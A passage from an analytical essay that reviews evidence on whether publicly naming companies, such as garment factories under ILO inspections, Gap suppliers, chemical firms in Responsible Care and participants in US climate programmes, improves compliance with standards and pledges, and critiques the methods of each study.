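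Their other test of this explanation is weaker. Among the remaining 1,005 residents, whose invitation didn't mention any public benefit, visibility raised sign-ups only from 6.1 to 8.6 per cent, which was not significant. Yoeli and colleagues conclude that visibility works when people see joining as a contribution to the common good. But almost the same share signed the named sheets under both invitations (8.8 and 8.6 per cent). Visibility had a smaller effect because twice as many people signed anonymously when the invitation left out the public benefit, which concern for reputation doesn't explain.

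Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli (2016), in *Potential follow-up increases private contributions to public goods*, tested what people do rather than what they sign up for. They studied letters that encouraged 770,946 Americans to vote. Some letters added that the sender might telephone after the election to ask about the experience of voting. That sentence raised turnout by more than a typical letter does. Nobody published any names, so the result supports the idea that raising p, the chance that somebody notices, can change behaviour without publicity.

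### Games with money

Laboratory games let researchers control who sees what. In a typical public goods game, four players might each get $10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. Players are therefore tempted to free ride, as are companies that share a reputation.

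Yoeli and colleagues describe an American experiment that linked this game to a series of two-person games, so that players could respond to what their partners had given. Contributions were high. When researchers repeated the experiment with students in Romania, visibility had no such benefit, because the players there didn't punish those who gave little. Visibility seems to help only when the audience is willing to respond, which corresponds to S in the inequality.

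The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* finds that, on average, people behave slightly more generously when others can observe them, or when they merely feel observed. The effect is statistically significant but varies a lot with the circumstances. The near-tripling in California therefore looks like a favourable case, since the neighbours met often and were asked for little.

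People may also resist making their commitments public. Lokhorst, van Dijk and Staats (2009), in *Public Commitment Making as a Structural Solution in Social Dilemmas*, studied when group members would choose to set up a system of public commitments. They expected the choice to depend on how much people generally trust others and on what they expect in the situation. Games that impose visibility on everyone leave out this choice, which an organiser of corporate pledges has to take into account.

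### From people to companies

The California experiment measured who signed up, and signing up was almost all that participants had to do. The utility's contractor then installed a switch that let the utility adjust the air conditioning remotely. A company that signs a pledge still has nearly all the work to do, often over many years and at a cost that may grow. The finding that names increase sign-ups is therefore weak evidence about whether companies keep promises. It is also contrary to the theoretical worry that naming deters companies from signing, presumably because the Californians risked very little by joining.

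The Iowa and Jackson experiments measured what people did after agreeing, but only over months and for fairly small changes. Companies' pledges often involve expensive changes, and the display lighting results in Jackson suggest that publicity has much less effect when keeping a promise threatens sales.

A homeowner who agrees to save gas can turn down the thermostat that evening, but the executive who signs a pledge for a large company may not control the budget or staff needed to deliver it. Shippee and Gregory left out national chains partly because local managers often had no authority to join the study. They also thought large businesses would see the free advertisements as insignificant. A big company has a more valuable reputation to lose, but a single mention in the press may hardly affect it.

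The finding most likely to apply to corporate pledges is that the audience matters. Visibility had its clearest effects among neighbours and fellow students, who would see one another again and could easily notice who fell short. Few members of the public have that kind of relationship with a chemical manufacturer or an AI developer, but large customers, lenders, regulators and other companies in the industry often do. A named pledge is therefore more likely to change a company's behaviour if these groups read it and later ask whether the company kept it.

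## Natural experiments: garment factories named, unnamed and named again

Many garment factories have an audience of this kind because they depend on one or a few foreign brands for their orders. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, has inspected such factories since 2001 and has changed its policy several times on whether to publish each factory's results by name. Each change is a natural experiment, meaning that it affected many companies at once and no single company chose the timing.

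The factories did not sign voluntary pledges. Cambodia requires every factory that exports clothing to accept the inspections, and Haiti's trade agreement with the United States imposes the same requirement on factories there. Inspectors check the factories against labour law and international standards, which apply whether or not a factory has promised anything. The results are therefore evidence about company-level reporting combined with third-party verification, and provide little evidence about the effect of signing.

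These natural experiments have an advantage over most research on pledges. Inspectors asked much the same questions whether or not the public would see the answers, so researchers know how factories behaved when they weren't being named.

### Who inspects, and who sees the results

Better Factories Cambodia, the first of the ILO's programmes, grew out of a 1999 trade deal in which the United States offered to admit more Cambodian clothing if working conditions improved. Its inspectors arrive unannounced in teams of at least two, and the same team rarely visits a factory twice. They answer several hundred yes-or-no questions, such as whether emergency exits stay unlocked during working hours and whether the factory pays overtime correctly. A factory's compliance rate is the share of these questions on which inspectors find no violation.

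From 2007 the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that works with private business, took the model to other countries under the name Better Work. Two assessors usually spend two days at a factory, checking documents and interviewing managers, workers and union representatives. Both programmes also advise factories on fixing problems, so naming is always combined with practical help.

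The full report goes to the factory's managers and to brands that subscribe to the programme, but the information released to the public has varied. The dates below come from *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025) and from studies of single countries.

| Country | When the public could see results by factory name |
|---|---|
| Cambodia | 2001 to November 2006, and again from March 2014 |
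| Jordan | Until 2011, and again from July 2017 |
| Haiti | From 2010 in twice-yearly reports, and online from 2017 |
| Vietnam | From July 2017 |
| Indonesia | From 2017 |
| Nicaragua | From 2018 |
| Bangladesh | Never through Better Work |

The early Cambodian reports named a factory only after its second inspection, which gave managers one chance to fix problems in private. The current website is more selective, publishing every factory's record on 21 basic legal requirements after its second inspection. A separate list names the worst performers, judged on 52 requirements. Factories can ask for one extra visit to confirm improvements before their results appear.

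### When Cambodia stopped naming factories

In November 2006 Better Factories Cambodia stopped naming factories and published only industry-wide results. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, by Ang, Brown and colleagues, uses 1,154 inspections between 2001 and 2008 to examine what changed.

Factories met 83.4 per cent of requirements on average while the programme named them and 89.2 per cent afterwards, which at first sight suggests that naming did harm. After adjusting for the kind of requirement and the factory's main buyer, unions and owners' home region, Ang and colleagues still found compliance 5.1 percentage points lower in the naming period. The gap was 4.7 points when they compared each factory only with itself.

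The result was the opposite for meeting a requirement for the first time. Factories were 25 percentage points more likely to do so at an inspection in the naming period (0.248), and 45 points more likely when each factory was compared with itself (0.453).

Both findings can be true because improvements accumulate. A factory that has added an emergency exit is unlikely to remove it. Suppose inspectors check a factory against 400 requirements. It meets 300 at its first inspection and 360 at its second, both in the naming period, and 364 at its third, after naming has ended. Its average compliance is 82.5 per cent in the naming period and 91 per cent afterwards, although it made 60 of its 64 improvements during the naming period. Factories that joined later also started higher, with 88.3 per cent compliance at their first inspection against 82.5 per cent for those that joined earlier.

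But the figure of 0.453 is almost certainly too high. The measure seems to treat as newly met every requirement that a factory already satisfies at its first inspection, since Ang and colleagues find that first-time compliance is highest at that inspection. About 82 per cent of first-inspection answers (105,334 of 128,618) date from the naming period, so that period would look better on this measure even if naming had no effect.

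Ang and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each inspection, which largely avoids the problem. Their most cautious estimate covers only June 2006 to May 2007. In that year, a factory was about 20 percentage points more likely to have fixed a given problem by its second inspection if the programme was still naming factories (0.276 − 0.076 = 0.200). By the third inspection, this difference had disappeared.

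Even this estimate has no comparison group, because the risk of publicity ended for every factory in Cambodia on the same date. Ang and colleagues describe their approach as essentially difference-in-differences, but it compares how fast factories improved in two periods, not how a named group and an unnamed group changed. Managers presumably fix the easiest problems first, so progress would probably have slowed anyway. The programme was also adding training and advice at about the same time, which could have hidden some of the harm from ending publicity.

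A comparison of factories with different kinds of buyer is more persuasive. Ang and colleagues classed a buyer as reputation-sensitive if it published reports or web pages on its social responsibility. After naming ended, factories that supplied such a buyer kept improving, though more slowly, while average compliance fell at the others. Both groups operated in the same country at the same time, so a general slowdown doesn't easily explain the difference. However, the evidence is a graph of averages, with no statistical test of the difference.

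The inequality c < p × q × S predicts this divergence. A factory whose main customer doesn't care about working conditions has little to lose from breaking the rules, unless someone else can see its record. Ang and colleagues think that naming had kept these factories from free riding on the other factories' reputation. Neither group fell back to its starting point, just as the Iowa homeowners kept saving energy after learning that nobody would print their names.

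Better Factories Cambodia later reported in *Transparency in Cambodia's Garment Sector Working Conditions* that public disclosure "lowered the probability of non-compliance an average of 4.7%", citing independent research that it didn't name. The number matches the 4.7-point gap that Ang and colleagues found when they compared each factory with itself, but their table shows compliance 4.7 points lower in the naming period. If that table is the source, the programme reversed the sign, though an earlier draft of the paper may have presented the figure differently. The evidence for naming in the Cambodian data is that factories improved faster, even though average compliance was lower.

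### Naming again in Cambodia and Jordan

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Some of the brands whose clothes were made there said they had not authorised the work. That September, Better Factories Cambodia announced that it would start naming factories again.

Some factories improved conditions before they were publicly named. One in Phnom Penh, which inspectors had visited thirteen times in more than ten years, corrected 38 of its 47 violations in 2013. Better Factories Cambodia also reports that a third of the first 51 factories due to appear on the website made improvements beforehand. Like the Iowa experiments, this suggests that people respond to the expectation of publicity, but the programme chose the examples and had no comparison group.

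*Lights On* (Robertson 2019) compares published and unpublished issues within each factory. The website publishes 21 issues for every factory. Compliance with those issues improved by 2.6 percentage points relative to all other issues, and by 4.5 points relative to the minor issues that are not among the programme's 52 requirements.

These gains are relative to a general decline in Cambodia, where average compliance fell from 93.8 per cent in 2010 to 88.6 per cent in 2017. Robertson also tested when compliance with each group of issues changed direction. Only two groups, emergency preparedness and bonuses, went from getting worse to getting better around the time naming returned. Naming may have done more to protect the published issues from the general decline than to raise standards.

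Naming may also have affected the unpublished issues, which makes them an uncertain baseline. Managers could have moved money and staff from unpublished issues to published ones, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Or publicity could have led them to run the whole factory better, in which case it hides some of the benefit. And because the programme picked the 21 published issues for their importance, its advisers may have pressed harder on them whether or not the public was watching.

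The list of worst performers seems to have achieved nothing. Factories whose compliance was more than two standard deviations below average, far below nearly all the others, fell a further 3.6 points behind after naming returned. If Robertson identified these factories from their scores after 2014, part of the fall is automatic, because they were selected for doing badly in that period. But he also found that the low-compliance factories that closed were mostly small and especially likely to have domestic owners. Those without a reputation-sensitive buyer did particularly badly. Potoski and Prakash's point about companies that lack the staff or knowledge to comply applies here, since publicity alone provides neither.

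Jordan's clothing exports dropped sharply after the National Labor Committee, a campaign group, reported in 2006 that factories were withholding migrant workers' passports and described cases of rape and beatings. Better Work Jordan began in 2008 and published results for named factories until 2011, when it switched to industry totals. It began naming factories again after the World Bank tied some of its funding for Jordan to publishing results by factory.

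Robertson (2019), in *Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains*, applied the same method to 534 Jordanian inspections. Before naming returned, compliance with the 28 issues chosen for publication was about 4.2 points lower than with other issues. Afterwards it rose by 4.6 points relative to the others, which closed the gap. Other versions of the estimate range from 3.0 to 4.8 points. He found no significant change on child or forced labour, where nearly every factory already complied.

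Published issues about unions and collective bargaining did worse than unpublished ones. Social audits are poor at detecting violations of union rights, so this result may reflect the inspections as much as the factories.

### Vietnam, where factories could leave

Factories in Vietnam join Better Work voluntarily, so their situation is closer to that of companies that sign pledges. In August 2015 the programme told its members that it would publish their results on 26 issues, and the results went online in July 2017. Hollweg (2019), in *Firm Compliance and Public Disclosure in Vietnam*, studied 1,508 inspections of 461 factories between 2010 and mid-2018.

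She found that, within the same factory, the rate of non-compliance was 4.6 percentage points lower after the announcement. That is a large effect, since the average rate before the announcement was 9.8 per cent. But the average rate fell by only 1.9 points, to 7.9 per cent.

The method probably explains much of the discrepancy. Hollweg had no unaffected factories to compare with, because the announcement went to every member. She controlled for changes common to all factories in each calendar year. Only 2015 had inspections both before and after the announcement, so the estimate depends entirely on the difference between the two parts of that year. That was almost two years before the public could see any results. The estimate is also unstable, since non-compliance appeared to *rise* by one or two points when she let the effect differ by factory size or age.

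The published issues also did not improve significantly more than the unpublished ones. Hollweg takes this as a sign that managers weren't concentrating on the issues that the public would see. But the data would look the same if all the issues improved for reasons unrelated to naming.

A voluntary scheme that starts naming its members might also lose some of them. Hollweg estimates that factories were 29 percentage points more likely to leave after the announcement, but this figure is not credible. Her data count a factory as having left in the last year that it appears. They end in June 2018, and inspections are about a year apart, so many factories inspected in 2017 would not have had their next inspection yet. That made the departure rate for 2017 look like 74 per cent. The other years tell a different story:

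| Year | Factories inspected | Share that left | Non-compliance among those that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 139 | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| 2014 | 177 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| 2015 (announcement) | 219 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| 2016 | 253 | 12.3% | 13.2% |

Factories left no more often in 2015 and 2016 than in the two years before. But the 25 that left in 2015 had unusually poor records, so the prospect of publicity may have driven out some of the worst performers. Their departure would have raised average compliance among the remaining factories even if none of them improved conditions.

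Recruitment did not collapse either. First inspections fell from 75 in 2015 to 41 in 2016, then rose to 62 in 2017. The evidence from Vietnam gives little support to the theory that naming deters companies from joining, though these factories may have had buyers who wanted them to stay.

### Five countries compared with two

Li and colleagues addressed the missing comparison group by comparing countries. They analysed 5,330 assessments of 1,841 factories in seven countries between 2015 and February 2020. Five countries started publishing results through Better Work's website during that time, and the other two, Bangladesh and Cambodia, did not. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to test whether compliance improved more in the five that published.

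Li and colleagues also checked whether naming affected standards that the website doesn't show. The website publishes 24 of the 153 standards that inspectors assessed consistently. They divided the rest into 57 "similar" standards, which concern the same issues as the published ones, and 72 "distant" standards, which concern other issues. For instance, the website shows whether workers can leave the workplace freely, while a similar unpublished standard concerns employers who withhold wages to force people to work.

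The main estimates compare each factory with itself over time and remove changes common to all factories in a given month. A second set uses a method designed for policies that start at different times in different places, since those differences in timing can distort the first method.

| Standards | Number | Gain, main method | Gain, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
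| Unpublished, similar | 57 | 3.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Unpublished, distant | 72 | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |

All six gains are statistically significant, though the alternative estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 6.5 points for published standards. The main method implies that the average factory met about 0.6 more of the 24 published standards and about four more of all 153. Compliance in the two groups of countries had followed similar trends before naming began, which supports the parallel-trends assumption.

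Li and colleagues conclude that publicity led managers to improve their factories in general. If so, publishing a few well-chosen standards may be enough, and Robertson's comparisons within factories underestimate the benefit of naming. But the two studies don't entirely agree, because Robertson found a difference between published and unpublished standards in Jordan, which is in both studies. Vietnam may explain the discrepancy, since it had about four times as many inspected factories as Jordan in 2017 and Hollweg found no clear difference there.

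Published and unpublished standards would also have risen together if governments, buyers or Better Work's advisers had become more demanding in the five countries for reasons unrelated to naming. Similar earlier trends make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because the decision to name factories applied to whole countries and there were only seven of them. The published margins of error understate the uncertainty because they allow for similarities between inspections of the same factory, but not for events that affected every factory in a country.

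The comparison group also included factories that were already publicly named, because Cambodia had been naming factories on its own website since March 2014, before the study period began. Li and colleagues put Cambodia in the comparison group because that website is separate and covers slightly different standards. As a check, they reclassified Cambodia and Haiti as naming factories throughout the study period, which left Bangladesh as the only country that never did, and the estimated gains became larger.

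That is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but the result now depends on a single country. Even Bangladesh had some publicity, because a separate agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, published inspection results for individual factories. If publicity from other sources was already improving conditions in Bangladesh and Cambodia, the study underestimates the effect of naming.

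### Press attention to named factories

Publicity can come from journalists as well as from an official website. Li and colleagues counted each factory's environmental, social and governance incidents using RepRisk, a database of reports from news outlets and social media worldwide. About 11 per cent of the assessments were of factories with at least one recorded incident.

After naming began, each additional incident was associated with an extra gain of 0.35 percentage points on the 24 published standards and a loss of 0.42 points on the 72 distant ones. Compared with other named factories, a factory therefore gained about 0.08 of a published standard per incident and lost about 0.3 of a distant one. Li and colleagues suggest that poorly run factories under pressure moved resources to the areas that outsiders could see.

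The trade-off didn't cancel the general improvement. A factory with no incidents gained an estimated 2.8 points on distant standards, so it would take six or seven incidents to wipe out that gain. But the trade-off is a reason for caution when deciding which results to publish. Most factories seem to have improved across the board, while those under the heaviest scrutiny gave up some unpublished protections to look better on published ones.

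Li and colleagues also found that factories with better management systems, such as clear policies and staff responsible for carrying them out, improved more after naming began. That would fit the idea that factories need capability as well as willingness to improve. But the finding reversed when they reclassified Cambodia and Haiti, so it is weak evidence.

### Naming the factory or naming the brand

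Campaigners have mostly asked famous brands, not their suppliers, to be open. They reason that shoppers know the brands, and that the brands can put pressure on factories. To test this, Li and colleagues used an index by Fashion Revolution, a campaign group that scores the largest fashion brands on how much they publish about their policies, suppliers and efforts to fix problems.

Factories that supplied more transparent brands did not have better compliance, and their compliance did not improve more after naming began. The estimated extra gain on published standards was 0.000 points for each step up the transparency index. Li and colleagues found the same result using other years of the index or separate parts of it, such as whether brands list their suppliers.

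Weaknesses in the test make an effect harder to find. Li and colleagues knew the factories' buyers for only one year, and could match 42 per cent of the assessments to a brand in the index. They gave the others a score of zero, assuming that unlisted or unrecorded buyers were smaller and under less pressure. Treating missing names as a separate category didn't change the results.

Better Work's website also doesn't show which brands buy from each factory, so a reader who learns that a factory has locked fire exits can't connect them to a brand. This protects the brands' reputations. The study therefore shows that brands' general openness did not improve conditions at their suppliers. Publishing each brand's name beside its suppliers' inspection results might work better, but nobody in these studies tried it.

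Buyers seem to matter in other ways. In Cambodia, Ang and colleagues found compliance 4.2 points higher at factories with a reputation-sensitive buyer. In Jordan, Robertson found it one or two points higher at factories whose buyers purchased the inspection reports. Careful buyers may choose better factories, so these figures don't show that the buyers caused the differences.

### What a failing grade did at Gap's suppliers

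The clothing retailer Gap provides a clearer test of what buyers can do. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, studied ten years of audits at more than a thousand of its supplier factories. Suppliers must agree to Gap's code of conduct to do business with it. Auditors, mostly Gap's own staff, visit about once a year and deduct points for each violation according to its severity. A computer calculates the score after the auditor has left, and any factory below a fixed cut-off fails.

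Until 2016, Gap took a cooperative approach. When a factory failed an audit, Gap's staff told its managers, drew up a plan with them, and gave the factory more help and more frequent checks. Gap rarely ended a relationship over working conditions. In mid-2016 it kept the help, but purchasing managers, who control the orders, began telling failing factories to pass the next audit or risk losing Gap's business. Under an informal "two strikes" rule, a factory usually got at least one more chance. Gap then dropped more failing suppliers, especially those that failed twice in a row.

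Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories just below the cut-off with factories just above it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Those two groups should be almost identical apart from the grade, so any later difference is probably an effect of failing. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would be misleading, because they differ in many other ways.

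Under the cooperative approach, a failing grade had almost no effect on the next audit, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. Once a failing grade carried a threat, it raised compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, the compliance gain would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 79th percentile. Inspections by Better Work, which Gap does not control, confirmed the effect.

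For comparison, Li and colleagues' gains of 2.5 to 3.7 points on published standards are about 0.35 to 0.5 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because Gap's scores give more weight to serious violations. Gap's result also applies only to factories close to the cut-off, and factories far below it might give up.

Gap always knew which factory had failed, so the chances of noticing a breach (p) and of tracing it to the right company (q) hardly changed in 2016, but the loss that followed (S) rose. New managers had also taken over the supplier programme, and purchasing staff were paying more attention to working conditions, so the threat may not explain all of the improvement. But a private rating with nothing at stake had failed for years, even though it came with practical help.

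The Gap study doesn't test naming directly, because the grades were not public, but it does suggest why naming might work for some factories and not others. A published record lets every potential customer see what only the current buyer knew, but it hurts the factory only if some of those customers act on it. None of the ILO studies tracked whether named factories lost orders, which would be the most direct test.

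The threat had a larger effect on factories that had supplied Gap for longer, and length of relationship made no such difference before the threat existed. Long-term suppliers probably earn more from Gap's orders and would find them harder to replace, so they had more to lose, as in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model.

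## Pollution and climate programmes compared: company names against industry totals

Gap's suppliers knew which customer was reading their results and how it might respond. A chemical plant or power station has a larger, less defined audience of neighbours, campaigners, investors and regulators. Pollution programmes differ in how easily those people can trace results to one company. Researchers can check many of these programmes independently because American law requires large plants to report certain emissions, whether or not their owners have made a pledge.

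### Responsible Care and the plants outside it

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to follow it. The members' names were public, but their self-assessments went to the association.

King and Lenox avoided this problem by using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories have had to report their individual releases of listed chemicals since 1987. Their data run to 1996 and cover 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but members owned roughly a third of the plants.

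King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, because simply adding up the pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the size of accidental release that requires emergency action under American law, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

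The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but this stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme didn't make its members improve faster.

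The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members went on improving at about their old pace, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the non-members. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

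A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reviewed in Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, followed 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equals more than three years of that decline. Members' plants also polluted about 15 per cent more relative to their size, so higher production doesn't explain the gap.

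Since dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed a factor that made a company more likely to be in the programme but had no other connection to its pollution. One factor they used was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Such a company was in Responsible Care because its association had adopted the programme, not because it wanted protection from critics. The method fails if long-standing association members differed from other companies in ways that also affected how fast they cleaned up, which is hard to rule out.

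These studies test the effect of adding a pledge when company-level reporting already exists. Every plant that handled enough of the listed chemicals had to publish its releases, whether or not its owner had signed anything. The pledge didn't improve on reporting alone and may have weakened its effect, perhaps because membership worked as the kind of insurance that King and Lenox describe.

### Accidents, audits and unanswered questions

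Responsible Care looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that between 1988 and 2001 membership cut the likelihood of accidents at a company's plants by 69.3 per cent. It is odd that the same programme made plants safer but more polluting over the same years.

One explanation is that accidents are expensive for the company that has them. An explosion injures its workers, destroys its equipment and brings inspectors and reporters to a plant that carries its name. A steady release of a listed chemical does little of this, and appears months later in a database that few people read. In terms of the inequality c < p × q × S, a company may have had good reason to prevent accidents even without a pledge, and the association's workshops could show it how. Li, Khanna and Vidovic likewise argue that following safety rules is in every plant's interest.

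The gains in safety may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the programme mainly helped the companies that joined early, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or the rest of the industry caught up.

Meanwhile, outsiders struggled to get information from individual members. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which the programme required members to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those (about 19 plants, or one in ten of those called) answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but these did not check whether companies complied with regulations. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter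 of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

The association approved independent certification in 2002. From 2005, members had to have an outside auditor certify their management systems, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. The auditors check how a company manages its risks but do not rank companies by how much they pollute or how often they have accidents.

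Li, Khanna and Vidovic used a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,460 plants before and after 2005 and found no significant effect of certification on any type of accident, including fatal ones. Certification may have reduced pollution, however. They cite a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in which members' plants cut pollution by more than other plants did once certification began. Li, Khanna and Vidovic conclude that outside audits help where a programme has been failing and add little where companies already had their own reasons to comply.

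If the pollution result is right, it supports the prediction that an industry code without penalties works better after it adds outside checks. It would also mean that a company can respond to an auditor even when the public never sees the findings. An auditor who can withhold a certificate the trade association requires has some of the power Gap's purchasing managers had over failing suppliers.

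### Firms and trade groups in two climate programmes

In the early 2000s the American government ran two voluntary climate programmes at once, one for individual firms and one for whole industries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Climate Leaders in 2002 and asked each firm to set its own goal. The Department of Energy coordinated Climate VISION, which began in 2003 and used goals set by trade groups. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Climate Change* (2006) describes both programmes as they stood in November 2005.

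| | Climate Leaders | Climate VISION |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 firms | 15 trade groups |
| Estimated share of US greenhouse gas emissions | At least 8% | Over 40% |
| Participants with a numerical goal | 38 | 14 |
| Participants that had submitted emissions figures | 61 | 5 |

Coverage estimates show why a government might prefer aggregate pledges. Climate VISION reached thousands of companies through fifteen organisations, nearly all of which had a goal when they joined. Climate Leaders had to negotiate with firms individually, and about half of those firms still had no goal.

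The firms' goals were much easier to trace. Miller Brewing promised to cut its emissions per barrel by 18 per cent between 2001 and 2006, and Cinergy, a power company, promised to cut its total American emissions by 5 per cent between 2000 and 2010. The National Lime Association, by contrast, promised that its industry as a whole would use 8 per cent less fuel per ton of lime by 2012 than in 2002.

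A traceable goal can still be easy to meet. Pfizer promised to cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 per cent between 2000 and 2007. It would have met the goal with unchanged emissions if its revenue had grown by 54 per cent (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54), whether it sold more medicine or raised its prices. Four of the 38 firms set goals relative to a financial figure in this way.

The EPA guarded against weak goals to some extent by comparing each one with the improvement it expected from the firm's industry and wanting the firm to do markedly better. It also refused baselines earlier than 2000, so firms couldn't count old reductions. The Department of Energy compared the trade groups' goals with forecasts too, but it generally left the terms to the groups. The chemical industry promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 18 per cent between 1990 and 2012, and by its own account it had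 already cut them by 12 per cent in about the first ten years. It therefore needed a further cut of only about 7 per cent, from 88 to 82 per cent of the 1990 level. The department said it would count only reductions made after 2002 towards the national target.

Nine of the 14 trade groups with a numerical goal also said that meeting it would depend on government help, such as tax incentives or lighter regulation. A group that missed such a goal could blame the government.

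Neither agency had a written policy for participants that fell behind. The EPA expected a firm to agree on a goal within about two years, but 18 of the 51 firms that joined in 2002 and 2003 had not. EPA officials said they could phone, write to or remove a slow firm, but they had never removed one and preferred to keep working with firms that were making an honest effort. One firm had left because it lacked the resources to continue. The Department of Energy had no system for tracking how long its trade groups took and no deadline for reporting emissions. Its officials didn't expect to need to remove any group, because the groups understood "the political stakes involved".

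Naming did at least let outsiders see some of the gaps. GAO lists the firms that had set goals and, separately, the power companies in Climate Leaders. Comparing the two lists shows that Entergy, NiSource and We Energies had joined but had not yet set a goal. They may have been new members, but journalists could identify them and ask why they had no goal.

Climate Leaders firms at first appeared to have an excellent record of meeting their goals. Five goals on GAO's list ended in 2005, and the EPA told GAO that five firms had met theirs. If these were the same five, every goal that had fallen due was met. These firms had also been the quickest to choose a short deadline, so they were probably among the most confident of meeting their goals.

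GAO could not say how much either programme had reduced emissions. Sixty of the 74 firms belonged to other EPA programmes, and some belonged to trade groups in Climate VISION. The same cut by General Motors, for example, could have been counted both as its own and as part of the car industry's. It was also unknown what participants would have emitted without the programmes. In 2002 government forecasters expected emissions per dollar of American economic output to fall by 14 per cent by 2012 without any new policy. By 2006 higher energy prices had raised that forecast to 17 per cent, compared with the President's national target of 18 per cent.

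This comparison can't isolate the effect of naming, because the two programmes differed in many other ways. The EPA gave each firm up to 80 hours of technical help and visited at least one of its sites. The audit supports the narrower claim that firms with their own goals had sent in far more of the information needed to check them.

### A public register in which companies chose what to report

The Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry published results under companies' names but let the companies choose what to report. Congress ordered the registry in 1992, partly so that companies could use it to demonstrate their reductions. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describes the original 1994 rules as "intentionally flexible" to attract as many participants as possible. A company could choose which gases to report, and could report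 its total emissions, total reductions or just one project.

The Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2005* (2006) lists 221 companies and other organisations by name. Anyone could download their reports, except those of the two that had asked for confidentiality. But 100 of the 221 chose to report only projects, so their entries gave no figure for the organisation as a whole.

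Companies could also choose what to measure their reductions against. They could use their actual emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, or an average of those years, or they could estimate what they would have emitted without the project. Of the projects on the registry's main form, 95 per cent used the estimate. Suppose a utility emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and 11.5 million in 2005. If it estimated that it would have emitted 12.5 million in 2005 without its projects, it could report a reduction of 1 million tonnes for that year, even though its emissions had risen by 1.5 million since 1990.

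The Energy Information Administration preferred such estimates because they are meant to isolate a project's effect. But the company making the claim also supplied the estimate and had an incentive to make it high.

Electric utilities also had to file detailed fuel records with another federal agency. Kim and Lyon used those records to calculate the utilities' actual emissions and compared them with the registry. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), an account of an early version of the study, emissions had actually risen in 323 of 550 reports, or 59 per cent. Utilities that stayed out of the registry tended to cut their emissions.

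The registry probably didn't cause its participants to pollute more. They were large companies facing growing demand, so they would have burned more fuel anyway. Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on the change in their emissions per unit of electricity. Lyon said the companies weren't lying about their reductions but were taking advantage of lax rules.

It is less clear whether campaigners pushed companies into the registry or kept them out. The university's 2007 account reports that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. The published paper instead reports that pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to take part, and suggests that the groups saw the programme as greenwash. Because the finding changed direction between versions, neither account deserves much weight.

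The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006. Large emitters could now "register" reductions only if they reported emissions for the whole organisation and showed an overall reduction. Companies could still report selected projects without registering them, so the University of Michigan's account is not quite right that all participants had to report companywide. Some companies wanted equal recognition for registered and unregistered reductions, but the department refused because large emitters would then have had less reason to pay for a full inventory. The department encouraged independent verification but did not require it.

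Companies' own figures remain a weak basis for judging them. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, describes a study of the voluntary emissions estimates of 724 large American companies from 2010 to 2024. When companies later corrected their figures, they usually raised them. A company could therefore appear to have kept a pledge in the year it fell due, and to have broken it once the figures were corrected a few years later.

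### Japan's industry-wide pledge, reported as met

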